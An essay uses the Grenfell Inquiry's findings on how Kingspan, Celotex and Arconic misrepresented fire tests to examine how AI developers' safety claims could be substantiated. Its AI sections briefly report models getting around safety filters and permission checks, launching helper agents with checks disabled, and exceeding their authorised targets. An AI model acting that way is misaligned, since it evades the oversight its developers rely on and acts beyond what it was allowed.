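# Construction product testing and truthful claims as a model for certifying AI safety claims

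## Safety claims, tests and the burden of proof

A safety claim is a statement by a manufacturer or an AI developer that its product is safe, or that it performs to a stated level in a way that bears on safety. Manufacturers make such claims about insulation, cladding and fire doors. AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, make them about how a model behaves and what harm someone could do with it. Most buyers cannot check either kind of claim. In Britain, the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017 put manufacturers' claims under scrutiny, and the Building Safety Act 2022 then gave ministers wide powers to regulate construction products. Whether a government could make AI developers prove their claims in the same way depends largely on the burden of proof, meaning who has to produce the evidence that settles a question and who loses if nobody produces it.

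The fire at Grenfell Tower, a residential block in London, on 14 June 2017 was the UK's deadliest residential fire since the Second World War. The flames spread up, down and around the building mainly because its refurbished outer walls had panels of thin aluminium sheets with polyethylene between them, a plastic that acted as fuel. Foam insulation behind the panels contributed. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, a public inquiry led by Sir Martin Moore-Bick, concluded that the walls did not adequately resist the spread of fire and so broke the Building Regulations. Its *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) explains how such products came to be chosen. It covers what the manufacturers tested, what they knew of the results and what they told the people who specified the products.

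### From a fire test to a purchase

A claim about a cladding panel normally starts with a fire test, which the manufacturer commissions from a laboratory under a published standard. In the European "single burning item" test, the laboratory must test the panel in the form builders will use, either riveted or folded into a hanging cassette, and burn at least three specimens. The mean of the three results decides the grade. If that mean falls short, the laboratory may burn two more specimens, discard the highest and lowest of the five results and use the other three.

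The laboratory then writes a test report recording what happened to those specimens. Warrington Fire, a British laboratory, stated in its report on a panel it tested in 1997 that the results applied only to the specimens tested. Such a limit is a validity condition, a stated fact that must stay true if anyone is to rely on the result. Classification then turns the measurements into a grade such as "Class 0", a British fire rating. A designer can conveniently compare grades without opening a test report, but can therefore miss the validity conditions.

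A certificate goes further than the evidence alone, because a commercial body such as the British Board of Agrément reviews that evidence and certifies that the product complies with a standard, legislation or official guidance. Manufacturers show the certificate to customers as independent assurance, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry considered that certificates had become "a powerful marketing tool" by the time of the tower's refurbishment. The Board issued one for the Grenfell panels, Arconic's Reynobond 55 PE, in January 2008. Arconic sent it to Harley, the cladding contractor, in April 2014, specifically to support the panels' use on the tower, and Harley passed it on to Rydon, the main contractor, and Studio E, the architects. The panels themselves reached Harley through a fabricator, CEP, which bought flat sheets from Arconic and made them into cassettes. The certificate covered only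 the fabricated form.

So the architect depends on the certifier to have read the tests correctly. The certifier depends on the manufacturer to hand over all the results, including the bad ones, and everybody depends on the laboratory to have followed the procedure. Morrell and Day, in *Introduction and executive summary*, the opening part of a review that the government commissioned after the fire, sorted the allegations before the Inquiry into four groups, and between them these cover almost the whole route:

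- manufacturers kept back relevant information;
- testers did not follow proper procedures;
- certificates or classification reports lacked proper support from the assessment;
- manufacturers made claims that went beyond the evidence or misled.

Testing, certification and accreditation are easy to confuse, partly because accreditation sounds like a further approval of the product. A test establishes what happened to the specimens tested. Certification is a judgement that a product meets a requirement. Accreditation applies to the organisations that test or certify. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses whether they are competent. Accreditation doesn't show that a tested product is safe, since a competent laboratory can test a dangerous panel and accurately report that it burns. UKAS is not a regulator and has no enforcement powers.

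Part of this system is compulsory. Under the Construction Products Regulations, a manufacturer must publish a declaration of performance before it puts a covered product on the market, and must support the declaration with conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets set requirements. The manufacturer may assess some products itself, but an independent body must carry out or oversee the assessment of others. The Regulations cover only products for which an official standard exists. Morrell and Day estimated that, at the end of 2021, this was about a third of all construction products, with 20,000 to 30,000 not covered. They called the estimate anecdotal because nobody had kept a proper list. They could find no prosecution under the Regulations since 2013, and noted that the rules mainly served to let goods move freely in the European single market. By their account,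 Britain had a system for checking products against standards but no specific system for testing whether products were safe.

### From an evaluation to a system card

An AI developer evaluates a model by giving it tasks, or having experts try to misuse it, and scoring its responses. The developer reports the results in a system card, a document published with the model that covers its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a representative example, although the company has since released version 5.2.

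Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in that card itself and measured the results against its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which defines thresholds of catastrophic risk and commits the company to testing for them. The company also publishes a risk report on all its models every few months, and the system card records how the new model changes the overall assessment. A separate compliance framework explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice that goes with the EU AI Act. Customers mostly see these claims in shorter form, in a launch announcement.

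Users and governments therefore depend heavily on the AI developer's own account. Outside evaluators take part, but they depend on the company for access and time. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It kept control of its methods and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. In Anthropic's process, outside findings inform a decision that the company makes itself, and nobody issues a certificate.

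The claims that come out of this process differ a good deal in what it would take to check them.

Some safety claims are measured rates. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 getting around safety filters or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching helper agents with the checks switched off, in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" (a completion is one output from the model). Anyone with the logs could recount that, but the figure covers only what the monitoring caught in the use that Anthropic monitored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch announcement from September 2026, includes a rate aimed at customers. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, against 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards". OpenAI does not state whether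 GPT-6 Astra was also tested without them.

Others are statements that a model has not crossed a danger threshold. A model crosses Anthropic's "CB-2" threshold if it can substitute for the scarce human experts whose absence is now the main obstacle to developing new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold", though no single test produced that finding. Biology experts who tried to misuse the model gave it a median usefulness score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. One chemist scored it 0, while two others found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. In another exercise, teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and graders could not reliably tell the teams with specialists from the teams without. This last result is, if anything, evidence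 that the model crosses the threshold, and Anthropic concedes that it holds its judgement "with some uncertainty".

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviews these cards as they appear. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he agreed with Anthropic when it reached the same conclusion about the next version, but complained that the company had not made clear what score would have changed its mind. Unless a company fixes a failing score in advance, an outsider can disagree with a threshold claim but will struggle to show that it is wrong. A model that crosses a threshold may also still be released. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), and released it with what the company described as its strongest safeguards yet.

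General assurances are the hardest to test. In the September card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, as "low rather than very low", a higher rating than before, after incidents during its cybersecurity evaluations. No experiment can produce that rating directly, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the assurance into eight numbered claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and includes a section on limitations, so a critic can challenge one premise at a time. OpenAI's launch description of GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" gives a critic much less to examine, though the company offered the 0% result as one piece of support.

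### Three duties

Suppose a manufacturer makes a rubber seal for the front doors of flats and wants to print on the packet that the seal holds back smoke for thirty minutes. It tests three seals. Two last thirty-five minutes and the third leaks after twenty. The legal consequences depend on which duty the law imposes, and on whom.

A substantiation duty applies to the claims on the packet. The manufacturer must hold adequate evidence before it prints them and must produce that evidence on demand. If it had run no tests, it would be in breach even if the seal later turned out to work perfectly. With the mixed results, it cannot print "thirty minutes", though it might be able to defend a weaker claim. It can still sell the seal in a plain packet, because the duty covers only its claims.

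Under prior approval, a manufacturer can't avoid having to prove the seal is safe by selling it in a plain packet with no claims. The seal stays off the market until an authority accepts the evidence that it is safe, so a manufacturer with no tests can't sell it. A manufacturer with two good results and a leak probably can't sell it either, at least until it explains the leak or runs more tests. If the leak was a fluke, a good product is delayed and the manufacturer bears the cost.

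Now suppose the law lets an authority ban a product only when it can show grounds for a ban. The seal goes on sale first, and the authority has to find evidence against it, perhaps by buying and testing seals. If it finds none, sales continue. If it has only the same three results, the outcome depends on how strong the grounds must be. A statute might require proof of danger, or only reasonable suspicion. The people behind the doors bear the risk until the authority meets that standard.

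| | Who must produce evidence | Of what | If there is none | If it is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantiation duty | Manufacturer | The claim on the packet | The claim goes, the seal may stay | The manufacturer must weaken or drop the claim |
| Prior approval | Manufacturer | The safety of the seal | No sale | No sale until the authority is satisfied |
| Grounds for a ban | Authority | The case against the seal | Sales continue | Usually sales continue, depending on the legal standard |

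Real rules mix these. The declaration of performance resembles a substantiation duty, except that the manufacturer of a covered product must make a declaration rather than stay silent. The general safety requirement is a proposed British rule that construction products outside existing product standards must be safe when they reach the market. It would put a duty on the manufacturer without requiring prior approval. Morrell and Day worried that authorities would mostly discover a breach after the product was already in a building. The housing ministry, MHCLG, consulted on the requirement in early 2026 and hoped to bring it into force in late 2027.

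Inconclusive evidence is common in AI testing too. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the model scored in the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to separate strong models and because the targets were simulated people. It released the model. An authority whose approval was required before release could have delayed it until a better test existed, but one that had to justify a ban would have had little evidence to support it.

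### The model and the product

Strictly speaking, a model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the AI developer sets through training. The product that people call "the model" in ordinary speech also contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words, safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests, and often tools such as a web browser or a command line. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic offers Fable to the public with strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos to vetted organisations with looser ones.

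A safety claim that holds for an AI product may not hold for the underlying model without its filters. SecureBio asked several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, all built on the same underlying model, for help in evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. Every version with the full production safeguards refused every request. An early version with the biological filters switched off refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. The model's behavior without filters matters because an attacker may find a way past them, and because the company may turn them off for customers it trusts.

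After release, any of these parts can change. New weights usually come under a new name, and they can follow one another quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November. Instructions are easier to change, and they affect results. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better when Anthropic tested it with the safety instructions the company uses on its own website. Safeguards can change within days. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated June 9, but the company had revised it by June 11 because it had already replaced the safeguards on using the model to develop other advanced language models. Tools change too. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it also updated Codex, the software the model uses to operate a computer, and reported that the two together completed tasks 1.9 times as fast as before.

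## How Kingspan cited a fire test after changing its product

Construction products also change after release, often without changing their names. Kooltherm K15 is a rigid insulation board made of combustible phenolic foam with foil on both faces. Kingspan Insulation has made it in Herefordshire since 2002. A wall containing K15 passed a large fire test in May 2005. By September 2006 Kingspan was selling a board with different chemistry and different foil under the same name, but it kept citing the 2005 result until October 2020. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry reconstructed this history from internal documents and the evidence of the people who wrote them. Little K15 was used on the tower, but the Inquiry examined it because it considered that Kingspan's conduct had encouraged unethical practices among suppliers of insulation for high-rise buildings.

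The 2005 result was valuable because Approved Document B, the government's guidance on meeting the fire safety rules in the Building Regulations, advised that insulation on buildings over 18 metres tall should be of "limited combustibility", and no version of K15 could meet that description. The guidance offered another route, testing the complete external wall under BS 8414, a British large-scale fire test, and showing that it met the criteria in a guidance document called BR 135. This route allowed K15 on tall buildings, but only as part of a wall that had been tested.

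### How BS 8414 works

*BS 8414-1:2015 + A1:2017 test on a ventilated façade system* (Farrington, 2017) describes a test that the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a British fire laboratory, ran for Kingspan in October 2017. The sponsor of such a test specifies a full-scale section of wall, which installers build on the laboratory's rig. The wall has a main face and a narrower wing at right angles to it. At the foot of the main face is an opening two metres square, and the cladding must reach at least six metres above the opening. The rig carries everything that would go into the real wall, including the brackets, the insulation, the air gap, the barriers meant to stop fire spreading up the gap, and the outer panels, known as the rainscreen. Part 1 of the standard, BS 8414, covers walls backed by masonry, and Part 2 covers walls backed by a steel frame.

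The laboratory then lights a crib, which is a stack of timber, inside the opening. This imitates a fire that has taken hold of a room and is coming out of the window. Timing starts when the temperature outside the wall, 2.5 metres above the opening, has risen by 200°C. Sensors higher up, at what the standard calls level 2, then measure the temperature just outside the panels, in the air gap and inside the insulation to show whether the fire is climbing. In Farrington's test, timing started 1 minute 55 seconds after ignition. Staff put out the crib after 30 minutes and watched the wall until an hour had passed.

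BR 135 sets the criteria for passing or failing a wall on these readings. Broadly, the level 2 temperature in each layer must not go above 600°C in the first fifteen minutes. In Farrington's test the outside temperature reached 606°C, but only nearly 24 minutes after timing started, so the reading did not count against the wall. Howard (2015), in *Kingspan Insulation Cladding system with a Terracota tile rainscreen*, classified a later K15 wall for BRE and also checked the cavity inside its steel frame and whether the fire had burned right through. Tiles fell off that wall, but it still met the criteria, because falling pieces do not by themselves mean failure. If flames come over the top of the rig, the laboratory stops the test early.

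The procedure doesn't test the insulation in isolation, so a pass doesn't certify the board itself, nor does a failure show that the board was at fault. How far the fire climbs also depends on the joints between the panels, whether the panels melt, where the barriers sit and what is behind them. Kingspan now publishes both its passes and its failures, and K15 behind Alpolic A2, an aluminium composite panel, has both passed and failed, in different configurations. The failures also include a wall insulated with Rockwool, a mineral wool that designers use because it does not feed a fire.

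### The wall that Kingspan tested

BRE tested Kingspan's wall on 31 May 2005. LABC, the organisation that supports councils' building control teams, says the wall consisted of 60mm of K15 on blockwork, behind 6mm cement particle board. Kingspan chose the cement board to represent every non-combustible rainscreen, hoping BRE would write a report extending the result to all of them. Ivor Meredith, who arranged the test for Kingspan, and his manager Philip Heath agreed at the Inquiry that nobody would use such boards as cladding, then or now.

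BRE never wrote it. Meredith said that BRE had suggested the idea and then gone back on it. Sarah Colwell of BRE denied this, but the Inquiry found Meredith more convincing. In any case, Kingspan's managers knew BRE's position by January 2008 at the latest, because Meredith told them in writing that the "BRE are adamant that approval only applies to what is tested".

By then Kingspan had been telling customers otherwise for more than two years. A flyer it sent out from January 2006 described K15 as "awarded certification to BS 8414-1", although BS 8414 is a test method and does not lead to certification. After BRE complained, Kingspan eventually removed the words "certified" and "approved", but it kept the claim that K15, as a product, had been tested and was acceptable above 18 metres. From 2007 it also wrote "letters of suitability" for particular high-rise projects. BRE did not formally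 classify the 2005 wall against BR 135 until September 2015.

Kingspan made the reverse substitution with Class 0, the British fire rating. It took the foil off the foam, tested the foil alone on a non-combustible backing, and claimed the rating for the whole board. A Kingspan employee called this "a bit of a cheat" at the time. Kingspan defended it as a literal reading of Approved Document B, which referred to the surface of a composite product. The Inquiry called that reading artificial and the claim false.

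### The board that Kingspan sold

After 2006, even a builder who copied every other part of the wall tested in 2005, including the cement board, would not have reproduced it, because Kingspan had changed K15. The company had switched to a new mixture of blowing agents, the chemicals that make the foam expand, and had started perforating the foil. Lamtec, which made the foil, had warned Kingspan in July 2005 that gases from the burning foam could escape through the perforations and ignite, and that the fire performance would be significantly different. Dr Rochefort, Kingspan's technical director, thought the change insignificant because the holes made up less than 0.5% of the surface. Kingspan began selling the new board before it had finished testing it for fire.

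The Inquiry's account of the large-scale tests, up to the summer of 2014, comes to this:

| Date | Outer layer | K15 in the wall | Result against BR 135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2005 | Cement board | Old | Met |
| 20 December 2007 | Solid aluminium | New | Failed |
| 9 April 2008 | Rendered board | New | Failed |
| 24 April 2008 | Solid aluminium | New | Failed |
| 6 June 2008 | Rendered board | New | Failed |
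| 7 January 2014 | Laminate board | Not established | Failed |
| 19 March 2014 | Laminate board | Trial version | Failed |
| 7 July 2014 | Terracotta tiles | Trial version | Met |

Meredith described the December 2007 test as a "raging inferno". BRE stopped it early because the laboratory itself was in danger of catching fire.

Kingspan's managers told the Inquiry that BS 8414 tests a system, so some other component might have been to blame for the failures. This was logically correct, since the walls of 2007 and 2008 differed from the 2005 wall in their panels and backing as well as their foam. The company's barrister added, in *Transcript of Kingspan Insulation Limited's Oral Statement to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry* (Webb, 2020), that a very similar aluminium wall had failed soon afterwards with non-combustible mineral fibre in place of K15. But Kingspan also had evidence about the foam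 by itself. In April 2008 Meredith reported small-scale tests in which the new K15 caught fire faster than the old and gave off about twice the heat.

It's hard to believe Kingspan made the system argument in good faith, because it used the argument only for the failures. When a wall passed, Kingspan told customers that K15 had passed. Kingspan Off-Site, a sister company that had sponsored two of the failed tests, asked why the K15 had kept burning for more than half an hour after the crib was out. Heath and his colleagues claimed to be surprised and pointed to details of the rig. They didn't mention that the successful test had used a different foam. Heath then wrote to a colleague, "I'm spinning so much I'm dizzy".

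The old result also appeared in certificates. The British Board of Agrément (BBA) issued one for K15 on 27 October 2008, stating in words Kingspan had proposed that in the BS 8414 test "the product meets the criteria stated within BRE 135". Heath had also suggested replacing "blockwork" with "non combustible" in the description of what stood behind the insulation, saying "it might allow us a little spin in the future". The new wording hid the fact that Kingspan had no successful test on a steel frame. Two months later the BBA proposed a correction stating that the test covered one specific construction on masonry walls. Heath told his staff to "let the file gather dust", and the correction probably did not appear until 2013.

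In May 2009 LABC went further and certified that K15 "can be considered a material of limited combustibility", though no test had shown this or could have. Within days Heath ordered an end to fire testing of K15. In June he confirmed that Kingspan would rely on the certificate "until we are challenged".

The challenges came, and they led to the tests of 2014. The only successful test that year, in July, used a trial foam and foil that Kingspan never sold. Meredith had taken steps to have the "trial" labels removed from the boards before they went to BRE, which called them simply K15 in its reports. Kingspan then used the result to sell the standard board. No wall containing the new K15 as sold met the criteria in a BS 8414 test until March 2015, more than eight years after the product reached the market.

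### What would have exposed the two errors

A competent buyer with a description of the test rig and the building's drawings could spot that the tested wall was unlike the real one, as one did in October 2008. In the email chain *RE: Kooltherm K15*, which ends with a message from Heath (2008), Greg Sinclair of the façade consultancy Wintech explained why the 2005 result was irrelevant to a development called City Park. The test wall's tightly butted cement boards had kept fire out of the air gap early in the test. It also had one fire barrier half a metre above the flames and another a metre below the crucial sensors. City Park's cladding was more than 65 metres high, with open joints and no such barriers.

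Sinclair was commenting on an email in which Kingspan had cited the new BBA certificate to the contractor. Kingspan had sent the contractor a copy the day before, ahead of the official date of issue. The contractor's project director, Neil Brook, forwarded Sinclair's analysis to Kingspan the next morning. He pointed out that the certificate referred readers to Kingspan for advice on buildings over 18 metres, and that Kingspan seemed reluctant to give him guidance. Heath replied to his own colleagues with an obscenity about Wintech and a threat to sue it.

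Sinclair saw what was wrong with the wall without inside information. But nothing in the emails suggests he knew the foam had changed, and it is hard to see how he could have. To discover that the test came before the change, a buyer would have needed the dates of both. The BBA certificate gave neither, and Kingspan was reluctant to send customers the test report.

The BBA could have found out if it had had the results of the four failed tests and a specification of the board tested in 2005 to compare with the board in production. Kingspan's contract obliged it to report changes and new information. It reported neither, and its staff later told the Inquiry that the failures were not relevant to the approval they wanted. The surveyor who assessed K15 for LABC had less information than the BBA, only the BBA certificate and a brochure. The test report would have shown him that the result was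 for a wall, but he would have needed the same information the BBA lacked to discover that the foam had changed.

BRE was in a better position, since its staff had watched both foams burn. According to Meredith's report on the December 2007 test, they said unofficially that they did not remember the product behaving like that before. But in 2014, BRE could have reliably caught the substitution only by choosing the boards itself from ordinary stock or by checking their composition. Howard wrote that BRE had played no part in selecting the samples and so could not comment on how they related to the product on the market. He also limited the classification to the system as installed. Anyone who read these caveats would have learned that they had only Kingspan's word that the tested board was the one for sale.

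### Kingspan's reply

In October 2020 Kingspan wrote to BRE withdrawing the 2005 report and the reports of the March and July 2014 tests. The Anglo-Celt's *Grenfell Inquiry* reported that counsel to the Inquiry quoted Kingspan as conceding in the letter that the K15 tested in 2005 was "essentially a different product". A few weeks later Kingspan's technical director, Adrian Pargeter, denied under questioning that the company had acted dishonestly, according to Hopkirk (2020).

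Much of the company's case concerns Grenfell itself. Webb told the Inquiry that suppliers had delivered 145 sheets of K15, 5.2% of the tower's insulation boards by area, during gaps in the supply of the specified insulation, a rival product. Nobody had asked Kingspan whether K15 was suitable, and the company did not know it had been used until after the fire. He also cited government tests in which the type of panel used on the tower failed in under eight minutes, whether the insulation behind it was combustible foam or mineral fibre.

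Webb admitted "process shortcomings" over K15 and accepted that Kingspan should have run a new test after the change. But he said Kingspan had since repeated the 2005 test as closely as possible with current K15, and the wall had passed, one of fifteen successful tests of the current board. Kingspan still maintains that K15 is safe when builders install it correctly in a system that complies with the regulations, such as one that has passed BS 8414. In a letter to the housing secretary, Kingspan (2023) promised to pay its share of repairs if it was responsible for inappropriate use of the boards and if testing could not support leaving them in place.

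The Inquiry accepted that K15 made up about 5% of the tower's insulation and that Kingspan had not known it was used there. It mainly blamed the panels, but also found that foam insulation, including phenolic boards such as K15, contributed to the fire's spread. Kingspan nevertheless reads the final report as finding the type of insulation "immaterial".

The Inquiry rejected nearly everything Kingspan's managers said about the marketing of K15. It did not believe that Kingspan had cited the old test by mistake, and it held that the four failed tests were plainly relevant to the BBA's certificate because they were the only BS 8414 tests of the product in question. It found Pargeter's attempts to distance himself from the marketing dishonest. It concluded that Kingspan's conduct as a whole showed "deeply entrenched and persistent dishonesty" in pursuit of commercial gain.

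The later passes are evidence that particular walls containing K15 can meet the criteria, which matters a good deal to someone who owns such a wall. They can't supply the evidence Kingspan lacked in 2008, when it was making a claim about walls in general. They leave a gap even for an exact copy of the 2005 wall, because "current" K15 is only one of several versions. After the withdrawal, the housing ministry's *Retraction of three tests carried out on Kingspan K15 insulation* (MHCLG, 2021) told building control bodies to find every assessment that had relied on the three reports and to establish which version of K15 each building had.

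That left other people with a lot of work. According to Construction Management's *Grenfell*, the report of the March 2014 test alone had supported 29 desktop studies, which are paper assessments of walls that have not been fire-tested, even though the wall in the March 2014 test had failed.

### When a claim should lapse

Kingspan now handles such changes differently. When it changed K15's foil again, it obtained assessments, under a separate British standard, of whether some of the earlier test results still applied. Archived tests without such an assessment can support claims only about boards made before 18 October 2021. For its current claims, Kingspan describes the whole wall, including the panel thickness and the make of the cavity barriers.

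That is close to the rule the K15 case suggests. A claim should name the exact version and configuration tested, and it should lapse when either changes materially. Deciding which changes are material is difficult, and it will be harder for AI models, which change far more often than foam boards. Rochefort judged the new K15 by its chemistry and the area of the holes, and on those measures it was nearly the same board. But the relevant property was fire behaviour, about which Kingspan had a warning from its supplier and then its own test results. So the manufacturer should have to show that a change does not affect the claimed property, and the claim should be suspended until it has shown this. Under such a rule, Kingspan could still have sold the new K15 in 2006, but it could not have cited the 2005 test.

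## How Celotex altered a test and Arconic withheld results

In May 2014, Celotex tested the same foam it sold but altered the wall around it. Arconic tested its cladding panel in the form builders would use, got a disastrous result and withheld it. A rule that a claim lapses when the product changes would therefore not have stopped either company. Celotex RS5000 made up most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, behind Arconic's Reynobond 55 PE panels.

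The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) reconstructs both histories from internal emails and witness testimony. Claude Wehrle, who handled fire certification at Arconic, refused to appear. He lives in France and relied on a French law that restricts giving evidence to foreign proceedings, so the findings about him rest on documents and his written statement.

### The boards in the Celotex test

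RS5000 is an insulation board made of polyisocyanurate, a combustible plastic foam. Celotex already sold the board as FR5000 but wanted a share of the market for buildings over 18 metres tall, where Kingspan's K15 was strong. Jonathan Roper, a recent business graduate who ran the project, noted that Celotex had missed sales of 70,000 square metres of insulation in about six months because it had no suitable product.

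Roper understood the rules. In November 2013 he told his manager, Paul Evans, that "realistically our product shouldn't be used behind most cladding panels" because it would burn. He thought that Kingspan had profited from the ignorance of architects and others, and that selling RS5000 honestly, only for walls that matched the tested one, would take "a complete re-education of the market".

Celotex first tried the foam in a BS 8414 wall test at the fire laboratory BRE in February 2014. After 26 minutes flames came over the top of the rig, and the laboratory stopped the test.

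For the second attempt, on 2 May, Celotex replaced the 8mm fibre cement panels on the outside with 12mm ones and narrowed the gaps between them. It also put 6mm boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, between the panels and the insulation in two places. It put boards at level 2 to make the sensors there less likely to go over the limit. The boards at the top of the rig gave the fire barriers a firm surface to expand against, which helped keep flames from coming over the top again. Celotex covered the boards with 8mm panels to keep the face of the wall as even as possible. These thinner panels were ruby-coloured and showed as red bands.

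This wall met the criteria in BR 135. Jamie Hayes, who had proposed the extra boards, recalled the BRE officer in charge saying that the wall would have passed without them. But Celotex never tested it without the boards, and no builder would normally put such boards at those two heights.

BRE issued its test report on 1 August 2014. The list of components left out the 6mm boards and the thinner panels covering them. One photograph, taken while the rig was being dismantled, clearly showed the white boards. Celotex had asked BRE to remove it, giving a false reason, but BRE left it in. Celotex then decided not to ask again, for fear that BRE would correct the list. Customers got an abridged version of a shorter BRE report that contained no photographs, and Harley, the cladding contractor at Grenfell, received a copy on 27 August.

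In its brochures Celotex called RS5000 "acceptable for use in buildings above 18m in height", wording it copied from Kingspan's literature. Further in, Celotex warned that the classification "applies only to the system as tested". That would have been a sound validity condition if Celotex had described the system truthfully, but a designer who heeded the warning and copied every listed component would still have specified a different wall from the one that passed. The Inquiry found that Celotex had intended to mislead both readers who relied on the 18m claim and those who read the warning.

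The omission also affected other people's work. In 2015 the fire consultancy Exova, unaware of the boards, used BRE's report for a desktop study of four common wall designs and concluded that three would pass. Debbie Berger, who had commissioned the study for Celotex, had found out about the boards the previous October and written "WTF?" on her copy of BRE's report, but had alerted nobody.

The National House Building Council (NHBC), which provides building control services, didn't know about the boards either, but it refused to accept RS5000 on tall buildings, partly because it doubted that anyone would build a wall like the one described. Celotex kept selling the product and ran no further test before the fire.

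### Arconic's two forms of one panel

Builders can rivet Reynobond 55 PE flat to a frame or hang it as folded cassettes, the form used on Grenfell Tower. Fabricators make a cassette by cutting grooves in the aluminium and then folding it. Wehrle said Arconic had expected cassettes to do better in a fire because they have fewer exposed edges. But the grooves expose more of the polyethylene core, and the folded ledges can collect molten plastic. The aluminium skins also deform more easily because no rivets hold them in place.

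European fire classes run from A1, for materials that do not contribute to a fire, down to F. The French laboratory CSTB tested the panels for Arconic, with these results:

| Date | Riveted form | Cassette form |
|---|---|---|
| December 2004 (reports issued January 2005) | B | Test stopped after 850 seconds, no class |
| June 2010 | B | No test |
| Mid-2011 | No test | Test stopped early; E after a small-flame test |
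| July 2013 | C | Test stopped early; E |
| January 2014 (Arconic's decision, no new test) | E | E |
| December 2014 | C | E |

Even the Class B results were doubtful. Wehrle told colleagues in 2016 that Arconic had got the first Class B result by "arranging" the system to pass. The Inquiry could not establish how, but noted that the test used a 50mm air gap behind the panel, whereas later tests used a more realistic 20mm.

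Arconic dismissed the first cassette result as a rogue result, yet did not repeat the test for more than six years. Meanwhile it told the market that Reynobond 55 PE was Class B whether riveted or in cassette form. In March 2010 Wehrle wrote to colleagues that the cassette's failure to reach Class B had to stay "VERY CONFIDENTIAL". That July he assured a customer that the riveted panel was the worst case and that its result covered the other systems, which the Inquiry found he knew was false.

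He was more open with a Spanish customer in November 2011, admitting that the cassettes were Class E. The customer called that "close to spontaneous combustion". Around the same time, Arconic noted internally that it could keep selling polyethylene cassettes in countries with less restrictive rules. It later dropped Class B from its brochures without explanation.

In February 2014 Wehrle told the sales staff that all Reynobond 55 PE was now Class E and that they could no longer use the old classification. Deborah French, who sold the panels in Britain, read the message, but that April she sent Harley, without comment, a BBA certificate that still gave the impression that the panel was Class B. Only one British supplier appears to have learned the true class of the cassettes.

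In a 2005 brochure, Arconic used 1997 tests of an earlier panel, Reynobond 160 PE, to claim the British Class 0 rating for Reynobond 55 PE. The earlier panel's results were good enough for Class 0, but it had different coatings and a core made in the United States from a different type of polyethylene.

On 26 July 2006 Colin Southgate, then Arconic's British sales representative, warned senior colleagues that the 1997 certificate would expire by 2007 and did not cover Reynobond 55 PE in either coating. He admitted that Arconic had been giving customers certificates for the wrong products to see if that would keep them happy, and worried that this misled the market. Arconic responded by ordering British tests on a panel with thinner aluminium and on a fire-retardant version. It ordered none on Reynobond 55 PE, although British buyers almost always chose polyethylene cores.

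About a week after the warning, Wehrle applied for the BBA certificate. On a new form in February 2007, the BBA asked for all relevant data from the previous three years. Both December 2004 tests fell within that period, but Arconic listed only fire tests on the fire-retardant version. When the BBA asked specifically about the standard panel, Wehrle sent the riveted result as "the fire reaction certificate for our product Reynobond PE".

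The contract required Arconic to hand over any test data it had and to report new information immediately, but Arconic gave the BBA none of the cassette results before the fire. Claude Schmidt, Arconic's president, accepted that the 2004 cassette result would probably have stayed secret without the fire.

Arconic argued that designers had to decide whether the panel suited a particular building. The Inquiry accepted this in part, but said designers could not decide without the information Arconic was withholding. Arconic also argued that the certificate recorded only what the panel was capable of achieving. The Inquiry rejected this because people who relied on a certificate were entitled to a complete account, including any form in which the product performed worse.

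This case also shows a weakness in a rule that only requires companies to have evidence for their claims. Arconic could have supported its Class B claim with a genuine laboratory report. An authority would have needed to see the unfavourable results too, or at least to notice that the report covered only riveted panels, to detect the misleading claim.

### Why the outside checks failed

The BBA did not know that Arconic had tested a cassette. Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which certified RS5000 in August 2014, relied on a BRE classification report that did not mention the boards. The Inquiry described both certifiers as victims of dishonest manufacturers.

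The Inquiry did not accept that Celotex had deceived BRE. It concluded that Philip Clark, the BRE officer who ran the test, knew about the magnesium oxide boards and deliberately left them out of the report to help Celotex, although it found no evidence that he had anything to gain personally. Clark said he had been unaware of the boards, but he had signed for the thinner panels that covered them, and his head camera recorded him remarking that a flame had died down "now that the board is there". The installer said nobody had tried to hide the boards, and the wall stood for 17 days after the test.

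The checkers could have found many of the other errors in papers they already had. CSTB had stated that the panel's Class B rating applied only to the riveted form, yet the BBA issued a certificate covering both forms. The BBA also wrote that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface", although its only Class 0 results were for the fire-retardant version. It accepted a test on solid aluminium sheet as evidence for the back of the panel. Between the first assessment and the fire, the BBA had no expert in how materials react to fire.

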